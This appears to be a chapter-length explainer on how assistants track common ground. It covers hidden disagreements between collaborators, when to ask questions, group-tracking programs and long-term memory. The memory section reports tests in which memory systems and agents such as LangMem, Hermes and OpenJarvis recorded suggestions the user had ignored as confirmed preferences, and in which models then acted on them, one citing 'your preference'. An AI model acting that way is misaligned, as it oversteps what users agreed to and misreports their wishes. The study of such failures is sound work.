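The map keeps rejected positions, which most notes leave out. If the hotel later halves its price, the planners can see that the only recorded objection to it no longer applies. They can also answer a colleague who asks in June why nobody considered the hotel.

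The basic notation doesn't show who made each argument, so the planners should add names to the workshop notes. The notes also need weights, which the notation lacks, because a reader who merely counts arguments may get the wrong answer. One serious objection, such as steps at the door for a participant in a wheelchair, can outweigh five small advantages.

### Disagreements that nobody has noticed

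A map of disagreements can contain only what people have said, so it won't show a disagreement between two people who use the same words for different plans.

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees. The lead means the old Lua-based version of Torch, a machine-learning library, because the client's code uses it, but the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, Torch's modern successor. A record like Farkas and Bruce's would list "the engineer will learn Torch" as common ground, since both accepted that sentence.

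Other misunderstandings are visible in the conversation, unlike the Torch example, where neither speaker hesitated or asked a question. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) examines conversational friction in online technical-support chats, meaning points where people have to stop and sort out what they meant. The friction often came from different assumptions about the task or different levels of expertise.

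Liu and colleagues define this situation formally. Each participant i has a public profile rᵢ, such as a job title, and also a private agenda gᵢ and tacit assumptions aᵢ. Let τ be the conversation, u(τ) its transcript and ι (iota) any matter at issue in it. What participant i would commit to on that matter afterwards is:

cᵢ(ι) = C(ι; rᵢ, gᵢ, aᵢ, u(τ))

The function C stands for how a person arrives at an interpretation. The hidden disagreements are the matters on which at least two participants would commit to different things:

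M(τ) = {ι : cᵢ(ι) ≠ cⱼ(ι) for some i ≠ j}

An illusion of alignment occurs when the conversation ends in apparent agreement but M(τ) isn't empty. The lead and the engineer share u(τ), so their different interpretations must come from their profiles, agendas and assumptions. The transcript doesn't contain the agendas and assumptions, so even a careful reader has to guess them.

Two participants can interpret an agreement differently without knowing it, so both would say no if asked whether they disagree. To find these hidden disagreements, Liu and colleagues have a language model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed on. Each participant answers alone. If they choose different options, they have interpreted the agreement differently.

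Suppose the user and the assistant have agreed to "have the room sorted by Friday". The question could be what will have happened by then:

- the assistant will have sent the booking request;
- the library will have confirmed the booking;
- the user will have paid the deposit.

Answering separately keeps one party from going along with the other. With fixed options, nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But the model still has to think of the right question and offer options that separate the two interpretations. Answers may also differ because of a badly worded question, so the participants have to confirm that the difference is real and that they hadn't already discussed it.

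Only some hidden disagreements concern the meaning of a word. Liu and colleagues classified those that they planted in artificial conversations and those that people confirmed after real meetings:

| What differs | Workshop example | Artificial | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard for success | "A good turnout" is 35 people or 60 | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| The method | "Send invitations" by email or by post | 13.3% | 20.7% |
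| The meaning of a term | "Participants" includes helpers or doesn't | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| The limits of the task | "Handle the catering" includes the dinner or doesn't | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| What one party takes for granted | The user thinks the treasurer has approved the plan | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Which thing they mean | "The large room", when there are two | 15.8% | 2.6% |

Looking for ambiguous words is therefore a poor shortcut. GPT-5.4 did much worse when it first picked the most ambiguous phrases and then asked about those than when it could ask about anything. The difference was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because its answer options separated the two interpretations better.

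### Testing the detectors

Liu and colleagues generated conversations with a known number of hidden disagreements so that they could measure how many a detector misses. For each conversation, GPT-5.4 invented two coworkers, gave them private agendas and assumptions, and planted two to four disagreements between them. It then wrote a conversation in which neither coworker openly debated these points. This produced 1,200 conversations for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing.

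Gemini 3 Flash then answered the detector's questions as each colleague, with access to that person's private information. The F1 score combines precision, roughly the share of the detector's questions that exposed a planted disagreement, with recall, the share of planted disagreements it found. Valid questions about other disagreements didn't affect the score.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly to list hidden disagreements | 32.2% |
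| GPT-5.4, writing multiple-choice questions | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writing questions | 28.0% |
| The same small model after training on the task | 51.8% |

Writing questions helped all nine models that Liu and colleagues tested, of which GPT-5.4 scored highest. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is striking that such a small model caught up. Stronger models have appeared since, so 49.5% isn't the limit for current models.

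In one test conversation, a product manager and a data scientist agree to "refresh the graph" behind a system that flags insider trading. The manager means rerunning the existing process on recent data, while the data scientist plans to change how the system builds the graph. The trained model exposed this and the other three planted disagreements with five questions. GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions and got credit for none of the four, though it found three real differences that nobody had planted.

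When the detectors could also read the colleagues' agendas and assumptions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 82.0% and the untrained small model's to 75.8%. Liu et al. conclude that detectors mainly lack private information, not reasoning ability. That is plausible, but the test's design guarantees some of the improvement. The planted disagreements follow from those agendas and assumptions, so giving a detector this information nearly gives it the answers.

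The simulated participants are also easier to question than people. In a repeated test, they gave their usual answer about 97% of the time, because their instructions largely determined it. A real engineer may never have thought about which version of Torch to learn and may pick an option on the spot. Every test conversation also contained planted disagreements, so the scores don't show what a detector does when everyone really agreed. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, judged which differences were valid and was one of the detectors tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two doctoral students checked the quality of the conversations, and the students found them somewhat less natural than Gemini did.

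### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

The better evidence comes from 18 real working meetings with 43 participants who were already collaborating on research or software. Three detectors generated questions from each transcript. The participants answered separately, without knowing which detector had generated each question, and then marked the differences they considered genuine and unspoken.

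The trained model exposed 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained small model. A disagreement counts as confirmed here if at least one participant confirmed it. The trained model's figure falls to 1.89 if a majority must confirm the disagreement and to 1.22 if everyone must. Liu and colleagues defend the looser standard by arguing that sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognize the difference. Even 1.22 per meeting suggests that hidden disagreement is common among such teams.

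Some of these disagreements may reflect questions the participants hadn't considered rather than conflicts between settled views. Asking each person the same question twice, as Marti and colleagues did, would help tell the two apart. The study also didn't follow the teams to find out how many of the disagreements would have caused trouble.

Hidden misunderstandings seem rare overall in the MapTask recordings, an older collection of conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map differs slightly. Neither can see the other's map. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used GPT-5 to label how each speaker understood 13,077 references to landmarks. The speakers had different landmarks in mind in only 1.8% of cases. The rate rose to 12.0% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other, like the two large rooms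 in the workshop example.

The two findings differ less than they seem to. The 1.8% comes to 239 misunderstood references in 128 conversations, or almost two per conversation, although several may belong to the same misunderstanding. The labels may also miss some misunderstandings. In one conversation, the person giving directions confused the finish with the start, and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half of it, but GPT-5 didn't detect this. It could see both maps, which may have made it harder to recognize what each speaker didn't know.

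MapTask speakers also have an advantage over people in meetings because they can check a description against the map at once. When one of them describes a meadow as "just below the blacksmiths", the other can look. The engineer who is learning the wrong Torch may not discover the mistake for a week. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) uses the term "common-ground overestimation" for acting as though the other party shares one's knowledge when it doesn't. Such an overestimate can do more harm the longer people work without comparing results.

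### Finding hidden disagreements in AI teams

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on teams of AI agents. After the agents discussed a task, a detector queried each of them separately. If their answers differed, they discussed the task again, and each had to name the assumption behind its choice and the smallest piece of evidence that should settle the disagreement. The tasks were 148 Python programming tasks and 65 problems in which each agent had information that the others lacked.

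| After the first discussion | Programming tasks solved | Shared-information problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents look for hidden disagreements themselves | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Questions from the untrained small model | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Questions from the trained model | 25.0% | 35.4% |

On the shared-information problems, the trained detector's questions helped much more than the untrained detector's, although both triggered extra discussion equally often and for a similar number of rounds. More discussion alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The absolute gains are modest, at about five more programs and seven more problems. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents also improved, from 28.4% to 31.1% on the programs and from 66.2% to 73.8% on the problems.

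Unlike most studies of hidden disagreement in people, these tests measure whether finding the differences improves the work. But every task had a correct answer, so the agents could often settle a difference by looking at the evidence. Two planners with different standards for "a good turnout" would still have to choose a standard after looking at the evidence.

### Using the method with an assistant

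Liu and colleagues recommend that everyone in a conversation consent to this kind of questioning and see the results. They warn against using it to monitor employees or judge their performance, because the model's answers are only guesses about people's private assumptions. They also advise treating a difference in answers as a reason to talk, not as proof of a disagreement.

An assistant that takes part in the planning should also write down its own answer before it sees the user's, as with forecasts. Otherwise, it may hide the difference again. Suppose the user thinks "sorted by Friday" means that the library will have confirmed the booking, but the assistant has written that it means the assistant will have sent the request. They can then agree on what has to happen and replace the vague entry with "library's confirmation due by Friday; assistant to send the request on Tuesday".

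## Unresolved questions and when to ask

Neither planner knows whether the old library has step-free access, and the question has been open in the workshop notes from the start. Unlike a claim, a question has no owner who can defend it or take it back, so collaborators will lose track of it unless the notes show its status.

### How a question enters the record

Suppose the user asks, "Does the library have step-free access?" Write S for the sentence and p for the claim that the library has step-free access. The question operator of Farkas and Bruce makes two changes:

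1. New Table = push(⟨S?, {p, ¬p}⟩, old Table). The question goes on top of the open issues, together with its two possible answers.
2. New projected set = {c ∪ {p}, c ∪ {¬p} : c in the old projected set}, minus any sets that are inconsistent. Every possible future splits in two, one for each answer.

A statement also adds its claim to the speaker's list of commitments. The question operator adds nothing to that list, so a user who asks is committed to neither answer. For example, people can reply "You're right" to someone who has claimed that the library is accessible, but not to someone who has only asked whether it is.

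Silence after a statement can pass for weak agreement, because the statement proposes only one outcome. A question leaves two outcomes open, so silence gives no reason to pick either. For example, if the library never replies to an email asking about its entrance, the assistant has learned nothing about the entrance.

Some questions favour one answer. Many linguists think that a speaker who asks "Isn't the library accessible?" already expects a yes. Farkas and Bruce suggest that even a neutral question slightly favours the answer that repeats its wording, since agreeing is simpler than reversing. An assistant writing to a busy front desk could therefore ask, "How many steps are there between the street and the reading room?", which contains no claim to say yes to.

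Other questions don't require an answer. Romanian speakers can add the particle *oare* to a question to show that replying is optional. Farkas and Bruce model this by keeping the old futures alongside the two new ones, so that leaving the matter open is one of the expected outcomes. They correctly predict that such questions sound wrong in exams and in court. "I wonder whether there's a ramp" probably has a similar effect in English, so an assistant that needs to know about the ramp shouldn't ask that way.

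### Which question comes first

For planning, Ginzburg's partial order of open questions works better than Farkas and Bruce's stack, which always puts the newest question first. In Ginzburg's *Non-Canonical Questions?* (2025), a new question normally becomes the current topic, and the next contribution has to bear on it, whether as a direct answer, an indirect answer, or another question on which the answer depends. With a partial order, planning agents can record that "Which venue should we book?" depends on "Does the library have step-free access?" and leave a question about napkins unranked.

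Łupkowski and Ginzburg (2016), in *Query responses*, describe a logical account of such dependence, in which a true answer to the second question narrows down the possible answers to the first. For example, an answer about the entrance narrows down the possible venues. *Questions under discussion* uses the term question entailment for a stronger relation, in which every complete answer to one question also gives a complete answer to another. "Which of the library's doors have steps?" entails "Does the main door have steps?", so an assistant that gets a complete answer to the first doesn't need to ask the second.

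Ginzburg also discusses the condition that a speaker may raise a question only if no shared fact already resolves it. For an assistant, this means searching the notes before asking. It also means a wrong entry among the shared facts can stop anyone from asking a question they need answered.

### Where a question stands

"Open" covers several situations that call for different next steps.

| Status | Entry in the notes | What would move it on |
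|---|---|---|
| Nobody has answered | Step-free access? Emailed the library on 12 March, no reply | A reply, or a phone call |
| Answered but not accepted | The front desk says yes; the user doubts it because the ramp was closed last year | Better evidence, or the user's agreement |
| Postponed | Ask which door is nearest once we know the room; return to this by 8 April | The choice of room, or the date |
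| Covered by a working assumption | Planning as if there are steps, for the ramp quote only | A reply from the library |

A reply doesn't always count as an answer. *The Interpretation of Questions in Dialogue* gives the example of a spokesman who responds to every question about a senator's suits with the same sentence about not responding to unnamed sources on a blog. The reporters rightly take this as a refusal to answer, although the spokesman never says so. If the library writes back only that it "welcomes all visitors", the access question still belongs in the first row.

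An answer can also be true but not enough. In an example from Ginzburg and Fernández's *Computational Models of Dialogue* (2009), a traveller tells a booking system that they need to travel some time in August, and the system has to ask which day. According to Ginzburg, whether an answer is enough depends on the asker's goal. "There's a side entrance" may satisfy a caterer with a trolley, but someone in a wheelchair also needs to know about the width of the door and the lift behind it.

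In Farkas and Bruce's model, even a full answer first goes on the answerer's list and on the Table, and it becomes common ground only after the asker accepts it too. Acceptance usually takes little effort, because people normally ask someone they expect to know. But the user who remembers the closed ramp can hear the front desk's "yes" and keep the question open.

Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, followed this process in recorded phone calls between friends and relatives. They kept a separate record of the common ground for each speaker, because the two can differ. In one call, A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", and B says no. Both records immediately include the fact that A asked. Neither includes the claim that B has been leading that life, because although B knows the answer, A doesn't yet know what B thinks. After B's reply,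 both records mark the claim as rejected and add its negation. Markowska and colleagues add the negation unless somebody denies it, which is more lenient than waiting for A to accept it.

People can also agree to drop a question, for example because neither can find the answer. The issue then leaves the Table, as it does when they agree to disagree. A question that the planners only want to postpone therefore needs its own entry, with a date or event for reopening it.

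### Asking, assuming or waiting

An assistant that asked about everything it didn't know would be exhausting to work with. A simple rule is to ask when

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the assumption it would otherwise make is wrong, L is what acting on a wrong assumption would cost, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the entrance is step-free. If it assumes step-free access and is wrong, moving the workshop at the last minute will cost 1,500 euros. If it plans for steps and is wrong, it will have spent 150 euros on a portable ramp that nobody needs.

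| Assumption | Chance that it's wrong | Cost if it's wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is step-free access | 20% | 1,500 euros | 300 euros |
| There are steps | 80% | 150 euros | 120 euros |

The less likely assumption is the cheaper one to make, at 120 euros, so the assistant should compare that with the cost of asking. Emailing the library takes a few minutes, worth perhaps 10 euros, so the assistant should ask.

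The estimates don't have to be accurate for this to hold. To rely on step-free access without asking, the assistant would have to be more than 99.3% sure of it, because 10 euros is about 0.7% of 1,500. The 1,500 euros also doesn't include the harm to a participant who is turned away at the door. Many organizers prefer a fixed rule of always asking about access, which leads to the same decision here as the calculation.

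Under the same rule, the assistant should not ask about napkins. If it has a 50% chance of choosing a color the user dislikes, and that mistake would be equivalent to losing 4 euros, the expected loss is 2 euros, which is less than the cost of interrupting the user.

One question may not be enough. Suppose the front desk always says yes when there is step-free access, but also says yes one time in ten when there are steps. After a yes, the chance of steps falls from 20% to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. Relying on the answer then has an expected cost of about 37 euros, so it is still worth spending another 10 euros to request a photograph of the entrance.

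The rule also assumes that the other party knows the answer. The user doesn't know whether the library has steps, so asking them would take up their attention without answering the question.

Waiting makes sense when the answer will arrive anyway, or when the question may stop mattering. Registrations come in without anyone asking for them, and the planners can add lunches until two days before the workshop, so the number of lunches can wait. It is less clear whether the email about the entrance can wait. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user will drop the library for other reasons by 8 April. Waiting until then would make the email unnecessary in those cases, saving 4 euros on average. But the library needs a final decision by 20 April, and suppose that a later email is 10 percentage points more likely to get its reply too late. In the 60% of cases where the library is still a candidate,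 a late reply would leave the planners with the 120-euro assumption. Waiting would therefore lose 0.6 × 0.1 × 120, or about 7 euros on average, which is more than the 4 euros it saves, so the assistant should write now.

### Labelling an assumption

While the assistant waits for the library's reply, it may still have to get a quote for the ramp. It can write: "Assumption, 12 March: the library has steps at the door. For the ramp quote only. Replace when the library answers." If the user agrees, both parties openly accept the assumption for the ramp quote, so it works like common ground there. It still differs from a shared fact in three ways.

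First, the question of whether the library has steps stays open. Under the condition Ginzburg discusses, agents could not ask it again if the answer were a shared fact. If the assistant drops the label and writes "the library has steps", a colleague who searches the notes will take that as the answer and cancel the email.

The purpose also limits what people may conclude from the entry. The planners think the library probably has no steps, and they assumed steps only because being wrong that way would do less harm. The assistant therefore can't use the entry to tell the user that the library is unsuitable.

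Finally, everything that depends on the assumption has to refer back to it. If the library replies that there is a level entrance at the side, somebody has to cancel the ramp. The budget line "Ramp: 150 euros (needed only if there are steps)" makes the item to cancel easy to find, and without the note in parentheses the ramp will probably stay in the budget.

### Whether language models ask

In Shaikh and colleagues' 2025 benchmark and Poelitz and colleagues' 2026 puzzles, language models often failed to ask when they needed to. Such tests measure whether a model asks, but not whether the question was worth interrupting the user. If a model misreads a general question about health, the user may lose only a few seconds. A wrong guess can do far more harm when an agent is about to pay a deposit or delete files, so a missing detail matters more.

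One possible remedy is to make deciding whether to ask a separate step, since the separate predictor helped a small model on Shaikh and colleagues' benchmark. Before each action that is hard to undo, an assistant would list its assumptions and apply the rule to each one.

### Tracking questions, evidence and facts automatically

So far, somebody has had to keep the record by hand. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that keeps one for a group working around a table. In its Weights Task, three people learn the weight of one of five colored blocks and have to work out the others with a balance scale.

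The program sorts claims into three banks. The question bank holds what the group still has to find out, the evidence bank holds claims with some support, and the fact bank holds claims everyone accepts. Each block could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams, so the question bank starts with 25 yes-or-no questions.

This record differs from lists of commitments because it includes an evidence bank. In the underlying logic, a person can have evidence both for and against a claim, but belief requires a consistent body of evidence. A claim can therefore gain support without anyone treating it as settled.

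People's remarks move claims between the banks. A statement adds evidence for a weight or against the weights it rules out. Accepting a statement removes the ruled-out weights, and when only one weight is left, it becomes a fact. Suppose the group knows that the red block weighs 10 grams and has just put the red and blue blocks on the scale.

| What someone says | Questions about the blue block | Evidence | Facts |
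|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Is it 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams? | none | red is 10 grams |
| "Looks like they're fairly equal" | Is it 10 grams? | blue isn't 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams | red is 10 grams |
| "Yeah, I suppose" | none | none | red and blue are both 10 grams |

In the recording, the first speaker then says that both blocks weigh 10 grams, and the speaker who had agreed answers, "wait, let's see." Khebour and colleagues count this as doubt and say that the claim is still only evidence. But their rules respond only to statements and acceptances, so the doubt has no effect, and the claim has already been derived from the accepted equality. People often accept the premises but hesitate over the conclusion, so a tracker that draws the conclusion for them will record agreement too early.

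The rules also treat one person's "yeah" as agreement from all three. Khebour and colleagues suggest adding a separate bank for each speaker, so that an agent could notice when only some of the group hold a belief.

To apply the rules, the program has to recognize which remarks are statements, acceptances or doubts. It received the participants' words, tone of voice, gestures and handling of the blocks, along with labels for how they were collaborating. People had corrected or written the transcripts and labelled the gestures and actions by hand, so the program didn't work from raw video. Only 271 of the ten groups' 1,822 utterances related to the common ground: 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts.

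The classifier reached a weighted F1 score of 0.61 out of 1, only slightly better than labeling every remark as a statement. That approach would score about 0.60 on the 271 pooled remarks without identifying any agreements. People also found the task difficult, and two annotators agreed only moderately on these labels (a kappa of 0.50).

Khebour and colleagues then compared the program's banks with those that the human labels would produce. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items that two sets share, divided by the total number of items in both. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. These are the averages over the ten groups:

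| Bank | All inputs | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Evidence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Facts | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Facts and evidence together | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The program mostly had the right claims but often couldn't tell whether the group had accepted them. Gestures and actions helped most with the facts, perhaps because people often accept a claim by acting on it. The fact score ranged from 0 in one group to 0.79 in another.

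These scores, including the 0.89, also depend on human annotations, which the program used to look up the claim each remark expressed. When it had to work out the claim from the words, it made mistakes that no listener would. One person said that the red and blue blocks were both ten, "in theory", and the program extracted the claim that red was 20, green 40 and purple 10.

The program's typical error was to confuse statements with acceptances. It took "yeah they're together" for an acceptance because it began with "yeah", although the speaker was making a new claim. It also took "so okay" for a statement when the speaker was agreeing. The first mistake treats one person's opinion as something the group has agreed on, and the second leaves a settled question open.

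### When each person sees only part of the plan

Everyone in the Weights Task can see the scale, but in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members start with different information. Three directors each see a picture of one side of a Lego structure. A fourth person, the builder, sees none of the pictures but is the only one who may touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure matches their pictures. It succeeds only if they are right, so a group can agree completely and still fail.

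Zhu and colleagues annotated ten groups and wrote rules that infer shared beliefs by assuming that people believe what they see, act on and say. When at least two people accept the same claim about a block, the rules create a common ground labelled with their names. If one of them expresses doubt, the rules remove that person's name, and if anybody negates the claim, the rules delete it. The names show which subgroup shares a belief, which Khebour and colleagues' single fact bank does not record.

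The researchers compared the rules with three language models on nine of the groups. The models received only the builder's actions in one test, and written annotations of speech, gestures and actions in another. They had to describe the structure, on the assumption that the blocks on the table reflect what the group has agreed on. The scores are Dice coefficients for the final structure.

| Program | Actions only | Speech, gestures and actions |
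|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, or GPT-5 where it left out answers | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The rules | not tested | 0.37 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the models drew side views in the first test and listed relations between blocks in the second. In the second column, the small Qwen model did best and the GPT-5 models did worst, getting nothing right for two groups. The rules' lead over them could be due to chance. When Zhu and colleagues scored the models after every turn, all of them did worse with the full annotations, and Qwen's average fell from 0.28 to 0.14. The annotations seem to have helped over a whole conversation but hurt over a single turn. Two of the three models are very small and newer ones have replaced the third, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

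When the researchers asked the models directly what the group believed, the answers overlapped little with what the rules inferred. The best average overlap at the end of a conversation was 0.36. This doesn't show whether the models or the rules were wrong, since the rules also only estimate what the group believed.

A tenth group took almost 54 minutes, compared with an average of seven for the others, and built the wrong structure. On that group, Qwen and the GPT-5 models matched the rules perfectly. Zhu and colleagues explain that the members were so confused that they shared hardly any beliefs, and the models correctly reported few or none. Noticing that a group has agreed on nothing is useful, but the perfect score overstates the achievement, because a program that always reported an empty common ground would also do very well on this group.

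### What an AI's questions do to a group

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tested agents that, unlike a tracker that only observes, join a group's discussion to slow it down when members hold conflicting beliefs. These agents mostly ask questions that prompt the group to reconsider its reasons, and they don't supply answers.

One task was a classic logic puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the group has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. An agent might ask a group that chose the 4 what it would learn from turning it over. The second task was the Weights Task, with the scale and the gestures described in words.

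Nath and colleagues argue that the usual training methods overlook something about groups. An agent's remark doesn't act on the conversation directly, because its partners interpret it first. The chance that the group ends up with action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ π_I(a′ | s) × π_C(a | s, a′)

Here π_I(a′ | s) is the chance that the agent makes the remark a′, π_C(a | s, a′) is the chance that its partners turn a′ into a, and the sum runs over every remark the agent could make. Nath and colleagues prove that two common training methods, DPO and IPO, produce agents that are optimal only if their partners leave their remarks unchanged. For example, an agent might recommend turning over the 7 without saying that the 4 is unnecessary, and the group might then turn over A, 7 and 4.

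They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in six ways. One of these, FAAF, was designed for such interventions and uses a description of the group's current disagreement. Each version then took part in 50 ten-turn conversations per task, with other language models as the players. In a second condition, the players were told to acknowledge the agent's remarks but not to act on them. The table gives the results for the Weights Task.

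| Training | Claims agreed at the end | Share wrong | Claims agreed, resistant players | Share wrong, resistant players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating single interventions | 4.3 | 12.4% | 3.9 | 9.9% |
| Imitating whole conversations | 5.2 | 9.4% | 4.2 | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 3.8 | 7.0% | 5.2 | 13.4% |
| DPO | 5.7 | 16.6% | 5.8 | 8.4% |
| IPO | 3.8 | 14.0% | 4.2 | 6.2% |
| FAAF | 5.1 | 7.1% | 8.3 | 7.8% |

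With ordinary players, groups with the DPO agent agreed on the most, but they also had the highest share of wrong claims, averaged over all turns. In the card puzzle, groups with the DPO agent similarly built up slightly more common ground than those with the FAAF agent, but 41.8% of them found the right cards, compared with 48.5% of the FAAF groups. A large common ground is therefore a poor sign of good collaboration if nobody checks the claims in it.

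Surprisingly, resistant players ended up agreeing on more claims with the FAAF agent than ordinary players did. Nath and colleagues suggest that resistant players settle on points, such as that purple is heavier than green, by repeatedly restating them. The count may also go up because the players word one belief in several ways.

The study has no groups without an agent, so it can show that one kind of training works better than another, but not that a group is better off with an agent than without one. Language models played all the participants, and GPT-4o read the conversations to decide what the group had agreed on, a judgment that was difficult for Khebour and colleagues' classifier. It is unclear which model played the participants, because the full study names GPT-4o-mini, while the short conference version, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026),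 names the larger GPT-4o.

Nath and colleagues want to repeat the experiments with people. The agent would then have to follow the discussion as it happens, so they propose connecting it to a real-time tracker such as TRACE (VanderHoeven and colleagues, 2025). If the tracker wrongly classified "yeah" as agreement, the agent would stay silent when the group most needed a question.

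## What an assistant's long-term memory preserves

An assistant that helps plan a workshop over several months has to know in April what the user agreed to in March. A memory system usually writes short notes after each conversation and later searches them for whatever seems relevant to a new request, rather than rereading all the earlier conversations.

Suppose the assistant tells the user, "From now on, I'll add a lunch to the order whenever someone registers." This proposes a standing arrangement, an agreed rule for handling future cases. The user asks about parking without responding to the proposal. When three more people register the following week, the assistant should ask before ordering three lunches, because the user never agreed to the arrangement. It can lose track of that fact at any of three steps.

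| Step | What the assistant does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Saves a note about the lunches | The note reads "User wants a lunch added for each registration" |
| Retrieval | Searches its notes for "lunch" | It finds the proposal but not the user's reply, which was about parking |
| Action | Decides whether to order | It has the whole exchange in front of it and orders anyway |

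### Five versions of the same history

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Jiajun Chen, Xinyue Chen and colleagues tested all three steps. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, each with five histories that are nearly identical except for the user's response. In one scenario, the assistant proposes to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free.

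| History | What the user does | What the two have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Says "Perfect, make that the default going forward" | The assistant accepts invitations when the user is free |
| Ignored | Asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Nothing |
| Never proposed | Hears no such proposal | Nothing |
| Revised | Accepts, then changes the rule in a later conversation | The assistant asks before it replies |
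| Limited in scope | Accepts, but only for friends from a painting class | The assistant accepts those friends' invitations |

Months later, a colleague named Kevin invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. If the user accepted the proposal, the assistant should reply to Kevin directly. If the user ignored it, or if the arrangement covers only the painting class, the assistant should ask the user first.

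Each history contains 18 conversations spread over two to five months. Each of the 160 scenarios has five versions, which makes 800 test cases. Half of the scenarios concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the user might delegate and conventions for working together.

If the researchers simply counted correct decisions, an assistant that always asked would do well on every case where nobody had agreed to anything. They therefore score the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario as a pair. Let s be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Over N pairs, the acceptance score, which the paper calls Sensitivity, is

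(1/N) × Σ s(accepted) × s(ignored)

The product is 1 only if the assistant acts after the user has accepted the proposal and asks after the user has ignored it. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that tossed a coin each time would score 0.25 on average. The scope score works the same way, except that both halves of a pair use the history with the limited arrangement. One request falls within the limit and the other outside it.

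People judged a sample of the cases without seeing the intended answers, and their judgments matched those answers 88% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether an assistant may act without permission if it tells the user what it has assumed.

LangMem, a library that extracts notes from conversations, scored 0.75 on an existing test of changing preferences with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, but its acceptance score with the same model was 0.23. Stricter paired scoring explains only part of this gap, since an assistant that made each decision correctly 75% of the time would still score about 0.56 if its errors were independent. Chen and colleagues tried four memory systems with four models, and no combination had an acceptance score above 0.23.

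### How a proposal turns into a preference

In one test, the assistant suggests buying audiobooks read by their authors instead of versions read by celebrities. The user replies, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem then stores the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later wants another audiobook, all four models follow this supposed preference without checking. Qwen tells the user that it chose the edition "per your preference".

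The note misattributes the suggestion, which came from the assistant. It also presents as settled a proposal that nobody accepted. A later reader can't detect either mistake because the note looks exactly like one that records a real preference.

Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made the same mistake with their own memory systems. Depending on the agent and the model, they stored 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals, and they recorded 86% to 100% of the stored ones as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Hermes with Qwen was the worst combination, storing more than 60% of all ignored proposals with a status the user had never given them.

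OpenJarvis also lost most limits on scope, keeping them in 4% to 11% of the limited arrangements it stored, compared with 59% to 73% for Hermes. OpenJarvis extracts facts from one turn at a time and has no field for acceptance or scope, so these losses aren't surprising.

Turning memory off would be a poor solution because memory also had benefits. With Qwen, turning it on made Hermes carry out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, but it also made Hermes ask for needless confirmation 24 points less often when the user had really agreed to an arrangement.

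The user could instead check what the agent writes. Hermes keeps a file of the user's preferences and personal details, which it writes itself, according to *Which File Does What?* by its developer, Nous Research. Nous Research also describes an optional setting that holds new notes, except those written in the interactive command line, until the user approves them. The user could then reject a note such as "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". However, one command approves all waiting notes at once, and a busy user will probably use it.

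Updating a note can remove the evidence for it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several memory systems, describing the source of a memory in Mem0 as "lost on update" and listing Memobase as deleting its sources. If the user later asks why the assistant thinks they like audiobooks read by their authors, such a system has no original message to show them.

In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter format. Their system, MEMIR, stores the exact words of a conversation separately from the claims that a model derives from them. Every claim must link to at least one supporting passage, and the model that answers questions receives both. On a benchmark of conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens, MEMIR averaged 48.3%, compared with 40.7% for the next best system. On questions about contradictory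 information, it scored 32.3% against 20.6%.

A note about an assistant's suggestion has to include the user's reply, or the lack of one, as well as a link to its source. A source link alone wouldn't have prevented the audiobook mistake, because the assistant did suggest author-read editions and a note saying so would have been correctly sourced.

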